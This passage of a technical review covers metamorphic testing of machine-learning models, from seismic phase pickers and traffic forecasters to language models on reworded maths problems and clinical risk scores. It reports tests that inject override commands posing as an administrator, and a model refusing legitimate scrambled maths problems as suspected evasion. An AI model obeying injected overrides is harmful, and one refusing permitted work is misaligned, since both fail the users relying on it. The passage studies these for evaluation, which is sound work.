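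This produced 21,624 event windows, which implies 1,272 originals. Shaheen and colleagues describe making the copies before randomly splitting the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. If they worked in that order, almost every test window had a shifted copy of itself in the training data, and the held-out accuracy would be weak evidence of how well the detector handles new earthquakes. In a separate test on two months of continuous recordings, the detector roughly doubled the number of known events. This is better evidence, although the recordings overlap with the period of the training events.

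Some archives don't store enough of the recording before and after the arrival for a real shift. For four such data sets, Münchmeyer and colleagues trained the picker EQTransformer on cyclically shifted recordings. A cyclic shift can put the arrival anywhere, but it creates a seam where the end of the recording is joined to its start. Choosing a random window from a longer recording avoids the seam. *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2025) trained PhaseNet models this way but always included the P arrival, and it notes that some bias in the arrival's timing remained.

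Training on shifted copies of a signal helps a network handle more positions but doesn't change its subsampling. *Making phase-picking neural networks more consistent and interpretable* (Park, Delbridge and Shelly, 2024) therefore combines systematic shifts during training with an anti-aliasing filter inside the network. On recordings from the Ridgecrest earthquakes, the network's scores depended much less on the choice of window. The scores could also be made to rise with an arrival's signal-to-noise ratio.

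Reliable scores matter because users accept only the picks that score above a threshold they choose. Abdullin and colleagues used PhaseNet to decide whether 30-second windows contained a tiny earthquake, and it classified 97% of held-out windows correctly. Yet they found it difficult to set a threshold that separated earthquakes from noise.

Some of the variation between pickers comes from training. *Predictive Distributions as a Data-Driven Indicator for Phase-Pick Confidence* (Park, Stevens and Delbridge, 2026) found that separately trained pickers disagree more about difficult arrivals. Training new models on labels averaged over several models substantially reduced the disagreement.

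### Pickers that tolerate shifts

In *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* (2025), the phase pickers PhaseNet and PickNet came close to satisfying the relation for small shifts. The researchers tested them on earthquakes roughly 200 to 2,000 kilometres away. They shifted each recording by 12 different amounts of up to 1.5 seconds in either direction, shifted the outputs back, and averaged them with the output for the unshifted recording.

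For PickNet, the standard deviation of the errors was 1.205 seconds without the shifts and 1.198 seconds with them. If the shifts had scattered the picks at random, averaging should have reduced the errors more. The researchers attribute the stability to time shifts during training. Despite this stability, PickNet was not accurate on these distant earthquakes, which came from a different data set than its training examples. Only 49% of its picks were within half a second of the analysts' picks.

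Rotation had a larger effect. A seismometer records motion in three directions, and rotating these axes mathematically cannot change when a wave arrived. Yet averaging over rotated versions made PickNet's picks about 0.14 seconds later on average, and PhaseNet showed a similar trend. This is probably because the pickers detect P waves mainly from vertical motion. Abdullin and colleagues found that the vertical component contributed most to PhaseNet's P picks, and rotating about a horizontal axis mixes this component with horizontal motion.

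The researchers also used disagreement to filter out bad picks. For each recording, they kept the original pick only if it and the picks from the shifted, rotated and frequency-filtered versions had a standard deviation below half a second. This retained 75.7% of PickNet's picks and raised the share within half a second of the analysts' picks from 49% to 63%, which implies that only about 5% of the rejected picks were that accurate. The filter needs no labels, but it cannot detect an error that is the same in all four versions.

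### Stretching time

Resampling a seismic recording, or playing it faster or slower, should change the predicted arrival times in proportion. *From Labquakes to Megathrusts* (Shi, 2024) reports that models trained on ordinary earthquakes also work at various sampling frequencies and on signals ranging from tiny fractures in laboratory rock to the largest earthquakes.

Whether time stretching should change a classifier's output depends on the task. The Ostrava study used time stretching, time shifts, noise and amplitude changes in training, on the assumption that none of these turns a quarry blast into an earthquake. In a heart recording, doubling the speed turns a normal 60 beats per minute into 120, so a heart rhythm classifier should change its output. Starting the same recording half a second later should usually leave the diagnosis unchanged. In speech recognition, a slightly faster recording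 should give the same transcript, with earlier times for each word.

### Forecasting models that pass

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many kinds of series, which can forecast a new series without further training. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two of them, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on road traffic. One relation they checked concerns units and offsets:

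f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b, for any a > 0 and any b.

Changing a temperature series from Celsius to Fahrenheit should change the forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit too. Chronos-2 and TimesFM both come close to guaranteeing this by design. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the input window, divides by its standard deviation, makes the forecast, and then reverses both steps. If the tester replaces x by ax + b, the mean m becomes am + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a. The network therefore receives the same standardised window as before, and reversing the steps produces the scaled and shifted forecast. TimesFM standardises its input in a similar way.

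The released models behaved as the proof predicts. When Bishi and colleagues doubled the values in a real window, Chronos-2's forecasts matched bit for bit. Adding 1,000 to the readings changed its average error by 0.78%, a change they attribute to a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. TimesFM's largest relative deviation was below 0.00002%.

In the 2019 study *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, the same behaviour would have counted as a bug. One of its relations adds a large constant to the test data only and requires the forecast to change by a different amount. The network was supposed to scale new data by the range of its training data, so a change of exactly that constant would have shown that it was using the wrong range.

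The relation can also be wrong for the task itself. A road has limited capacity, so doubling the traffic can cause a jam instead of doubling the later flow. When Bishi and colleagues gave a traffic network called Graph WaveNet the same kind of standardisation, the gap between its weekday and weekend errors narrowed from 43% to 26%. But its average weekend error was 27.9 vehicles per 15 minutes, higher than the 24.7 for a weekday-trained version with fixed scaling. The standardisation had removed information about the level of traffic, which the forecast may have needed.

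The proof doesn't cover noise either. Independent noise changes the standardised window, and nothing in the design limits how much that change affects the network's output.

### Weekends and missing dates

In the same experiment, Chronos-2 and TimesFM received the last 512 readings from each sensor, without dates. Changing the dates could not affect their input, so they satisfied the relation for new dates perfectly, even where it is false. In San Diego, where the sensors count vehicles, Chronos-2's average error was 29% higher at weekends than on weekdays, and TimesFM's was 8% higher. Resampling whole days gave a 95% interval of 13 to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2 to 20% for TimesFM, so TimesFM's increase could be due to chance.

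Almost all of the increase came from Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher and TimesFM's was 34% higher. On Sundays, Chronos-2's error rose by only 2% and TimesFM's fell by 10%. The length of the window probably explains this. At one reading every 15 minutes, 512 readings cover 128 hours. From 8 a.m. on a Saturday, the window reaches back only to Monday, so it contains five working days and nothing from the previous weekend. On Sunday, the window includes Saturday. The researchers also tried windows of 48 and 24 hours, which didn't solve the problem, but those are too short to include the previous Saturday. A window of more than a week would test this explanation better.

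In the other two data sets, which record traffic speed, errors fell on weekends, by 2 to 5% around Los Angeles and by about half around San Francisco. The effect of the calendar can therefore depend on the quantity being forecast, even on similar roads.

A simple rule based on the date had a lower error than either foundation model on the San Diego weekends. Bishi and colleagues used Chronos-2 on weekdays and a historical average at weekends, which gave a weekend error of 21.6 vehicles, compared with 26.1 for Chronos-2 and 23.8 for TimesFM. Adapting Chronos-2 to each new window without labels raised its weekend error to 27.8.

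They also tested whether a gap in the training data could be the cause, by training Graph WaveNet on different subsets. Its weekend error was 15.4 vehicles when it was trained on a random sample that included weekends, and 29.3 when it was trained on a weekday-only sample of the same size. Using all the weekday data reduced the error only to 24.7, so the amount of data mattered less than whether it included weekends.

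### Language models that read time series

Some language models answer questions about a time series, such as whether it contains an anomaly or what event will follow. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) built three versions of such a model on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One receives the series as a line plot with numbers on its axis. Another receives a "delay map", an image that places overlapping stretches of the series side by side and rescales them so the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. The third receives both.

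The researchers then edited the series in 2,020 multiple-choice questions whose answers should not depend on absolute values or the sampling rate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Noise has a hundredth of the signal's power at 20 decibels, a tenth at 10 decibels, and the same power at 0 decibels.

| Edit | Line plot | Delay map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 44.7 | 66.5 |
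| Divide by 10 | 58.2 | 43.4 | 63.4 |
| Multiply by 10 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 64.8 |
| Add five standard deviations | 48.9 | 44.9 | 62.9 |
| Noise at 20 decibels | 50.6 | 42.3 | 65.4 |
| Noise at 10 decibels | 47.4 | 38.3 | 62.4 |
| Noise at 0 decibels | 43.2 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| Smoothing | 50.1 | 40.7 | 60.7 |
| Resample to 256 points | 51.6 | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| Resample to 2,048 points | 52.9 | 42.8 | 66.8 |

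Rescaling and offsets barely affected the delay-map version, because they do not change the map. Its accuracy still differed by up to 1.3 points, which must come from something else, such as rounding or run-to-run variation. Other differences of about a point, such as the combined model's drop in accuracy at 20 decibels, may have the same cause.

Invariance to rescaling did not protect the model against noise. All three versions lost between 9 and 10 points when the noise was as strong as the signal. The most accurate version added the line plot to the delay map, which raised accuracy by 22 points but made the model sensitive to the axis scale again.

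These results are accuracies, so they give only a lower limit on the violation rate. Dividing every value by 10 raised the line-plot version's accuracy by 5.5 points, so at least 5.5% of its answers changed when none should have. The true share could be much higher, because answers that became correct offset answers that became wrong.

The losses under noise and smoothing are harder to interpret. Some questions appear to be about noise itself, and adding noise to those series can change the right answer. Smoothing can erase a brief spike that a question about anomalies depends on. Noise as strong as the signal may also hide the pattern from any reader, so the 20-decibel test, where the losses were only 1 to 2.4 points, is a fairer check of the noise relation.

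## Reworded and reformatted questions to language models

A tester can add noise to a signal at exactly 20 decibels or shift a photograph by exactly one pixel, but has no comparable unit for rewording a question. Whether two wordings mean the same thing is a matter of judgement, so it is harder to tell whether a changed answer is the fault of the model or of the edit.

### Edits that should preserve the answer

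Testers commonly paraphrase a question, introduce typing errors, reorder its sentences, add irrelevant material, change names or alter the layout. These edits usually leave the right answer unchanged, but any of them can change it.

| Edit | The answer should stay the same | The answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or paraphrase | "Tallest building" becomes "highest building" in a factual question | "Great" becomes "superb" when the task is to score how positive a review is |
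| Typing error | A reader can still recognise the word | "Capital of Chile" becomes "apitpul of Chile" |
| Reordering sentences | The sentences state independent facts | The sentences describe events in order |
| Adding a sentence | It has no bearing on the question | It corrects or qualifies an earlier fact |
| New names | The names only label people in a story | The question is about a real person |
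| New layout | The words keep their order and grouping | The layout carried information, as in a table |

The examples of synonyms and the misspelling come from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. Order matters in a story such as "Ann picks ten apples. She gives away half of her apples. She picks four more." Ann ends up with nine apples, but swapping the last two sentences leaves her with seven.

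In conventional software, a relation such as x² = (−x)² gives exactly one follow-up input for each x, which the tester can compute. The relation that a paraphrase should get the same answer is less strict, because a sentence has many paraphrases and some are closer in meaning than others. Testers can check mechanically that a few kinds of text edits preserve meaning, as Spiess and colleagues did by running their renamed Python programs. For ordinary prose, testers usually rely on human readers or another language model, and both make mistakes.

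### 36 relations on three older models

The broadest experiment with such edits is still the 2025 study by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni. They ran roughly 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and the average violation rate was 18%. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations from the 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, the oldest from 2018. The relations cover 24 tasks, such as translation and summarisation. Their tool, LLMorph, applies 36 of the relations automatically.

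The source inputs were 1,000 examples from each of four labelled data sets. The models had to answer questions about a passage, rate the sentiment of a sentence, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and state how two people or things in a text are related.

GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Rates varied more by task, from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for relations between people or things. The table shows some of the tests in which the output should have stayed the same.

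| Edit | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| None (the same input again) | 10% |
| Change the capitalisation | 10% |
| Add an unrelated sentence at the end | 11% |
| Translate into another language and back | 16% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Insert words | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 19% |
| Misspell words | 20% |
| Make keyboard errors | 21% |
| Replace words with others of the same category | 37% |

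The 10% violation rate for unedited inputs comes from run-to-run variation. It suggests that capitalisation and unrelated sentences had little effect, and that about half of the violations under paraphrasing or misspelling might have occurred without any edit. This comparison is approximate because tasks with two-part inputs had lower violation rates and count for more in most rows than in the row for unedited inputs, since the researchers applied most edits to each part separately and then to both. The 7-point difference between inserting words and leaving inputs unedited is a fairer estimate of what an edit adds, because both were tested on nearly the same mix of tasks.

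The researchers also repeated all 99,099 violating tests nine times. In 28% of them the relation failed every time, and in 62% it failed at least six times out of ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That is convincing for the 28%, but less so for the rest, because a model with no consistent answer to a question will often give different answers in two runs, whether or not the question was edited.

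Because the data sets had labels, the researchers could compare the relations with ordinary grading of the source outputs:

- In about 53% of tests, the source output was right and the relation held.
- In 27%, the source output was wrong but the relation held, typically because the model repeated its mistake.
- In 10%, the source output was wrong and the relation failed.
- In 11%, the source output was right but the relation failed.

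Ordinary grading caught more errors overall, but it missed the last group, in which the follow-up output was probably wrong. Grading the follow-up outputs against the same labels could have exposed many of these errors too, because under an invariance the source input's label is also correct for the follow-up input.

Some of the 11% must be false alarms, since only 62% of the violations in the hand-checked sample were genuine. The paper gives the size of this sample as 937 in one place and 967 in another, and Terragni repeats 937 in his later article. The sampling method supports 967. The researchers drew three violations for each of 108 combinations of task and relation on each of three models, which would make 972, but a few relations had almost no violations to draw from. Because every combination counted equally, however rarely it failed, the share of genuine violations in the whole experiment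 could be higher or lower than 62%.

Besides faulty edits, the automatic comparison of outputs caused many of the false alarms. It often failed to match "unknown" with a differently worded refusal to answer. It also counted "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I, although both are correct.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

Mathematics problems avoid the difficulty of comparing outputs, because two numbers either match or don't. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program could then fill in new values and compute the new answer.

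In one of their problems, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the rates change to $0.80 and $0.60, the answer should change to $38, so changing the numbers tests an equivariance. If only the names change, the answer should still be $31, which makes that test an invariance test.

The researchers made 50 variants of each problem, arranged them in 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models. Accuracy varied between sets by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than on the typical set of variants. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

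Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models were reproducing solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

### Statistical objections to GSM-Symbolic

The variation between sets is weak evidence for either idea. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that chance alone produces a wide spread of scores on sets of 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the number it solves has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than the gaps Mirzadeh and colleagues found.

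The original problems were easier for more models than chance can explain, possibly because their numbers were smaller. In one problem, the original total was 62 toys, while the template drew totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different sizes, and used this to predict how often they would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because the analysis covered a single template, it could not show how common the problem was.

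Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the variants tend to have larger numbers across the whole data set. They retested 20 of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and for 4 of those 8 the change was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers.

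The other 12 models may still have been affected, because 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points. But the better scores of 21 of the 25 models on the originals are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 25 answered the same 100 problems. If those problems happened to have easier numbers, most of the models would do better on them.

The case for memorised patterns is strongest for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B. Their accuracy fell on the variants only when the prompt contained the standard worked examples for GSM8K, and larger numbers made little or no difference. Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation for these two, though they could not rule out extreme sensitivity to prompt format.

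### Irrelevant additions

The largest drops in accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic paper came from adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such clauses added, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

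*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the added clauses were irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with these clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 GSM-Symbolic problems. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which would change the player's score.

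On the unchecked problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the original paper reported. On the 117 approved problems, they lost between 0 and 2 points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The basketball clause shows that at least some of the apparent failures came from invalid edits. But using a language model as the judge may make the remaining test too easy, because the judge is likely to reject the clauses that mislead language models. This is less of a concern because the other judge, Claude Opus, approved 36% of the clauses, compared with the first judge's 12%, and the loss on that larger set was still indistinguishable from zero.

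### Newer models on the same kinds of edit

Newer models lose little accuracy when a school mathematics question is only reworded. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models or settings, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, accuracy was 1.2 points lower on paraphrases than on the original GSM8K problems, and 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic. For GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, the losses were 0.1 and 1.3 points.

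They also made larger edits, giving a problem a new story but keeping the calculation. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumour. These edits lowered accuracy by an average of 4.0 points, or 8.3 points on GSM-Symbolic problems. The losses are probably larger than a random selection of new stories would cause, because the researchers discarded many variants that seemed easy, judging by the agreement of three other models.

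People checked every variant, but some ambiguity remained. In one example, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store and spends all but $11. In a harder version, the shopper "spent $1100" and ends up with 1% of her money as change. The answer is the same if she handed over $1,100 and got $11 back, but not if she actually spent $1,100. A model that takes "spent" literally would be marked wrong.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants, with 18 right answers becoming wrong and 5 wrong answers becoming right. Having the model write a program to do the calculation didn't help. With that method, 31 right answers became wrong, although the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. The remaining failures are therefore more likely to come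 from misreading the problem than from arithmetic errors.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests a wider range of edits. Golsefid started from the same 100 original problems as GSM-Symbolic and had a language model generate 5,673 edited versions at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks compared each version's numbers and meaning with the original and rejected 1,200 versions (21%). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for edits meant to preserve the answer, with more weight on versions whose text changed more.

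| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

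The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on everything except conflicting instructions. The weaker models were sensitive to different changes, which a single overall score would not show. Extra text lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by more than 20 points but did not hurt Phi-4 mini, which lost 25 points to misspellings and other noise.

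All four models did much worse with conflicting instructions, but the validity of this relation is debatable. The edits add text such as a hint to use the wrong operation, or a command to override the task, supposedly from an administrator. Golsefid counts only the answer to the original problem as correct. If a user writes a problem and then tells the model to ignore it, a model that obeys is not clearly at fault. The relation is easier to defend when the command comes from someone the model should not obey. Golsefid also tested questions edited to have no answer, where the output should change.

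### Scrambled problems and refusals

Some edits preserve all the information in a question but make it much harder to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 such edits to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others alternate the words of two problems, write the text along the edge of a rectangle, or replace words with their opposites and define the replacements. The prompt includes instructions for recovering the original for every edit except one, which only inserts "not not" before some words.

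GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy across the 13 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost much more, including 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. All the models lost relatively little accuracy when the edit only substituted or added words. The open-weight models did worst when an edit broke words into separate letters, probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters.

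Small differences in the arrangement of the text could greatly affect accuracy. When the researchers wrote the 2024 problems in a grid whose rows alternate between left to right and right to left, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of them and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the text ran down one column and up the next, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3-30B about 1%.

The edits keep only the mathematics equally difficult, although Golikov and colleagues describe them as keeping the difficulty constant. A model also has to unscramble the text, and it must do this and solve the problem within 32,000 tokens. The researchers counted any output that reached this limit as a failure. Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens on the problems written around a rectangle and solved none, so the limit may have cut off many of its attempts. These failures show that a model cannot reliably decode and solve a problem within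 the limit, but not that it would fail if someone reworded the problem in ordinary English.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. A refusal still violates the invariance, and it matters to a user with a legitimate request. But it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

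The researchers also tested whether a model solves a problem equally well after solving several unrelated ones in the same reply. The text of the problems was unedited, so the models didn't have to decode it. Accuracy on the last problem still fell for every open-weight model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, while the commercial models lost less accuracy.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring method

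Golsefid cites a 2024 result by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the way researchers score the answers.

Many benchmarks use a fixed rule to find the answer in a model's reply. A common rule takes the number after the words "The final answer is" or, if those words are missing, the last number in the reply. Suppose the correct answer is 36. A model might end one reply with "The final answer is 36" and another with "She earns $36, enough for 4 tickets." The rule takes 4 from the second reply, so the benchmark marks it wrong. If a new prompt format makes the second style more common, measured accuracy falls even though the model solves just as many problems.

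*Flaw or Artifact?* compared two ways of scoring replies on six data sets: fixed rules and a language model acting as judge. With the judge, accuracy varied much less from prompt to prompt. It was also higher on average, which suggests that the rules had rejected correct answers. Carefully designed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a tester can avoid the problem without using a second model.

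The same difficulty arose in other studies. Singh and colleagues added a language model to their scoring because fixed rules sometimes missed valid answers. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in their prompts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply, and many of its answers were empty. They think the model struggled to follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time.

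However, scoring cannot explain all the violations. One task in the LLMorph experiment was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It had only three possible answers, and the hand check found no errors in comparing them, but the violation rate was 17%. Some of those violations came from run-to-run variation and faulty edits.

*Flaw or Artifact?* also measured only how much accuracy varied between prompts, which misses changes in individual answers that cancel out. To measure how much of a model's sensitivity comes from scoring, a tester would have to apply both scoring methods to the same replies and count violations pair by pair.

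## Changes that should alter the output

A model that always gives the same output satisfies every invariance, so a model tested only for invariance can pass by ignoring its input. Such tests miss the failure that researchers call excessive invariance, in which the input changes in a way that matters but the output stays the same.

To catch this failure, a tester needs sensitivity relations, also called must-change relations, alongside invariances. Only a model that uses its input can do well on both. Suppose a tester has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and writes two new versions of every question, a paraphrase and a version with a different right answer. A model that always picks option A violates none of the paraphrase relations but all 100 of the must-change relations. A model that picks at random violates about 75 of the paraphrase relations and about 25 of the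 must-change relations.

Relations that require only that the output change are easy to satisfy by accident, because any different answer passes, including a wrong one. Relations that specify the direction of the change are stricter, but they usually require only that the output not fall, so a model that ignores the changed feature still passes.

### Loans and criminal records

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank's credit model in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. If the model refuses an applicant a loan, it should also refuse the same applicant with a lower income. They call this a 2-safety property because checking it takes two runs of the model. Checking the rule that the model should refuse an applicant with no income takes only one run.

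Nomos is a language for writing such properties, and comes with a program that turns each one into tests. A Nomos specification has a condition on the inputs, some Python code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. One specification is for models that rate an offender's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. It takes a person's record from the data, adds between 1 and 10 felonies, requires the total to be at most 20, and runs the model on both the original and the changed record. The rating for the changed record must not be lower than the rating for the original.

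The researchers did not test the income example, but they wrote 32 other properties for tasks that included credit decisions, hotel reviews and simulated robots, and ran 5,000 tests of each. At least one model violated 26 of the 32. On the reoffending data, a neural network and a decision tree had similar accuracy (74% and 72%) but violated different properties. Adding misdemeanours lowered the network's rating in about 620 of the 5,000 tests and never lowered the tree's. Adding prior offences lowered the tree's rating in 90 tests and the network's in almost none.

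No model violated the other six properties, but four of them held only because the models almost never used the relevant feature. A tester can detect this by also counting how often the output moves in the expected direction. If it never moves, the test can't establish whether the model uses the feature correctly.

Christakis and colleagues also used violations to improve a model in a simulated moon landing. If a lander lands safely, it should also land safely when the ground is lower, because it has more time. They added starting positions that had led to violations of such relations to the training data, and compared the modified training with the original in ten pairs of runs. The best model from the modified training had fewer violations in eight pairs and the same number in the other two, without a significant loss of reward.

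### Heart disease and intensive care

*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* proposes 12 relations for models that predict death, deterioration or sepsis in intensive care. For example, the predicted risk of death should not fall when a patient's blood lactate rises above 4 millimoles per litre, which can indicate septic shock. The researchers have not yet tried these relations on intensive-care models. Their pilot used a small, older data set on heart disease, with 61 test patients.

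They trained three models with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. The table gives the violation rates, counting only changes in estimated risk greater than 0.01, or 0.05 for the last row.

| Change to the record | Risk should | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
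|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age up 5 years | not fall | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure up 15 mmHg | not fall | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol up 30 mg/dl | not fall | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression up 1 | not fall | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | not change | 87% | 64% | 28% |

A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, so raising cholesterol moves every patient's estimate in the same direction. The 80% failure rate in its column therefore comes from a single negative weight, counted once for each of 49 patients. The other 12 passed only because their estimates fell by less than the tolerance.

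The results for ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that indicates poor blood supply, are suspicious because all three models usually predicted a lower risk of disease when it increased. The researchers report that 54.5% of the patients had the disease, whereas the figure in the original data is about 46%, so the labels in their copy may have been reversed. If so, the relations exposed a serious error that AUROC could not reveal, because reversing the labels in both the training and test data leaves AUROC unchanged.

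The last relation is false if the aim is to predict disease. Men of a given age have more heart disease than women, so an accurate estimate should change when the tester swaps the sex. The researchers included the relation as a fairness check.

They also planted a bug by making every blood pressure negative, then retrained the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007, but they report that the violation rate shifted by 31 to 67 points. The rate shifted because a filter for implausible records rejected all the negative pressures, so no tests ran and the rate was recorded as zero. The shift therefore does not show that the relation caught the bug, which a simple range check would have found.

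### Green fields and bare soil

Hassan, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *From Principles to Practice*, tested a model that identifies crops from a season of satellite images. Its predictions overlapped well with the true crop maps, with a score of 0.841 out of 1. They used four relations, with 5,000 tests of each:

- Moving the image dates by up to a week should not change the crop. The model violated this in 18.3% of tests.
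- Making all colour bands up to 5% brighter or darker should not change it either (21.4%).
- Neighbouring pixels in the same field should get the same label (9.1%).
- A field with a high vegetation index all season should never be labelled bare soil (47.2%).

The vegetation index compares reflected near-infrared and red light and is high where there are green leaves. The researchers call the 47.2% a physical inconsistency that ordinary scoring cannot detect.

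The figure is hard to interpret, however. The rule constrains a single output, so it is not a metamorphic relation in the usual sense. A directional version would raise the index throughout the season and require that the probability of bare soil not increase. The paper's nine crop classes also do not include bare soil. The closest is "other/fallow", and a fallow field can be green with weeds. A model that mislabelled nearly half of all green fields could hardly score 0.841 on a test set of growing crops, so the tested inputs must have differed greatly from ordinary ones, or the rule must have counted something else.

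Hassan and colleagues reduced violations of the first two relations by adding failed tests to the training data. For the vegetation rule, they added a step after the model that overrides any forbidden label. The overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8%. The override alone accounts for more than half of the drop, since setting the vegetation rule's violation rate to zero lowers the average of the four rates to about 12%. The override guarantees that the rule holds, but the model still makes the same mistake, and the replacement label is only another guess. The repairs lowered the overlap score to 0.819, from 0.828 for a version with all their other changes.

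### Asthma and pneumonia

Whether a directional relation is true can depend on what the prediction is for. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This pattern was real because hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because the networks might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody had noticed.

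Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die under existing care, compared with 10% of other patients, but 20% of those with asthma would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the others breaks the relation that adding asthma to a record should not lower the predicted risk.

For a hospital that wants to forecast next winter's deaths and does not plan to change its care, 5% is the right prediction and the relation is false. A model forced to satisfy the relation would predict too many deaths. But for a doctor deciding whom to send home, 5% is dangerously wrong, because it depends on the intensive care that patients would lose by being sent home. The hospital needs P(death | record), while the doctor needs P(death | record, do(send home)), where "do" means that the patient is sent home regardless of what doctors normally do in such cases.

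Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the mistake, because the held-out patients received the same care as the training patients. Deleting the asthma column doesn't solve the problem either. The model would then pass the test automatically, because the edit would no longer change its input, but it could still infer asthma from other data in the record, such as the patient's medicines.

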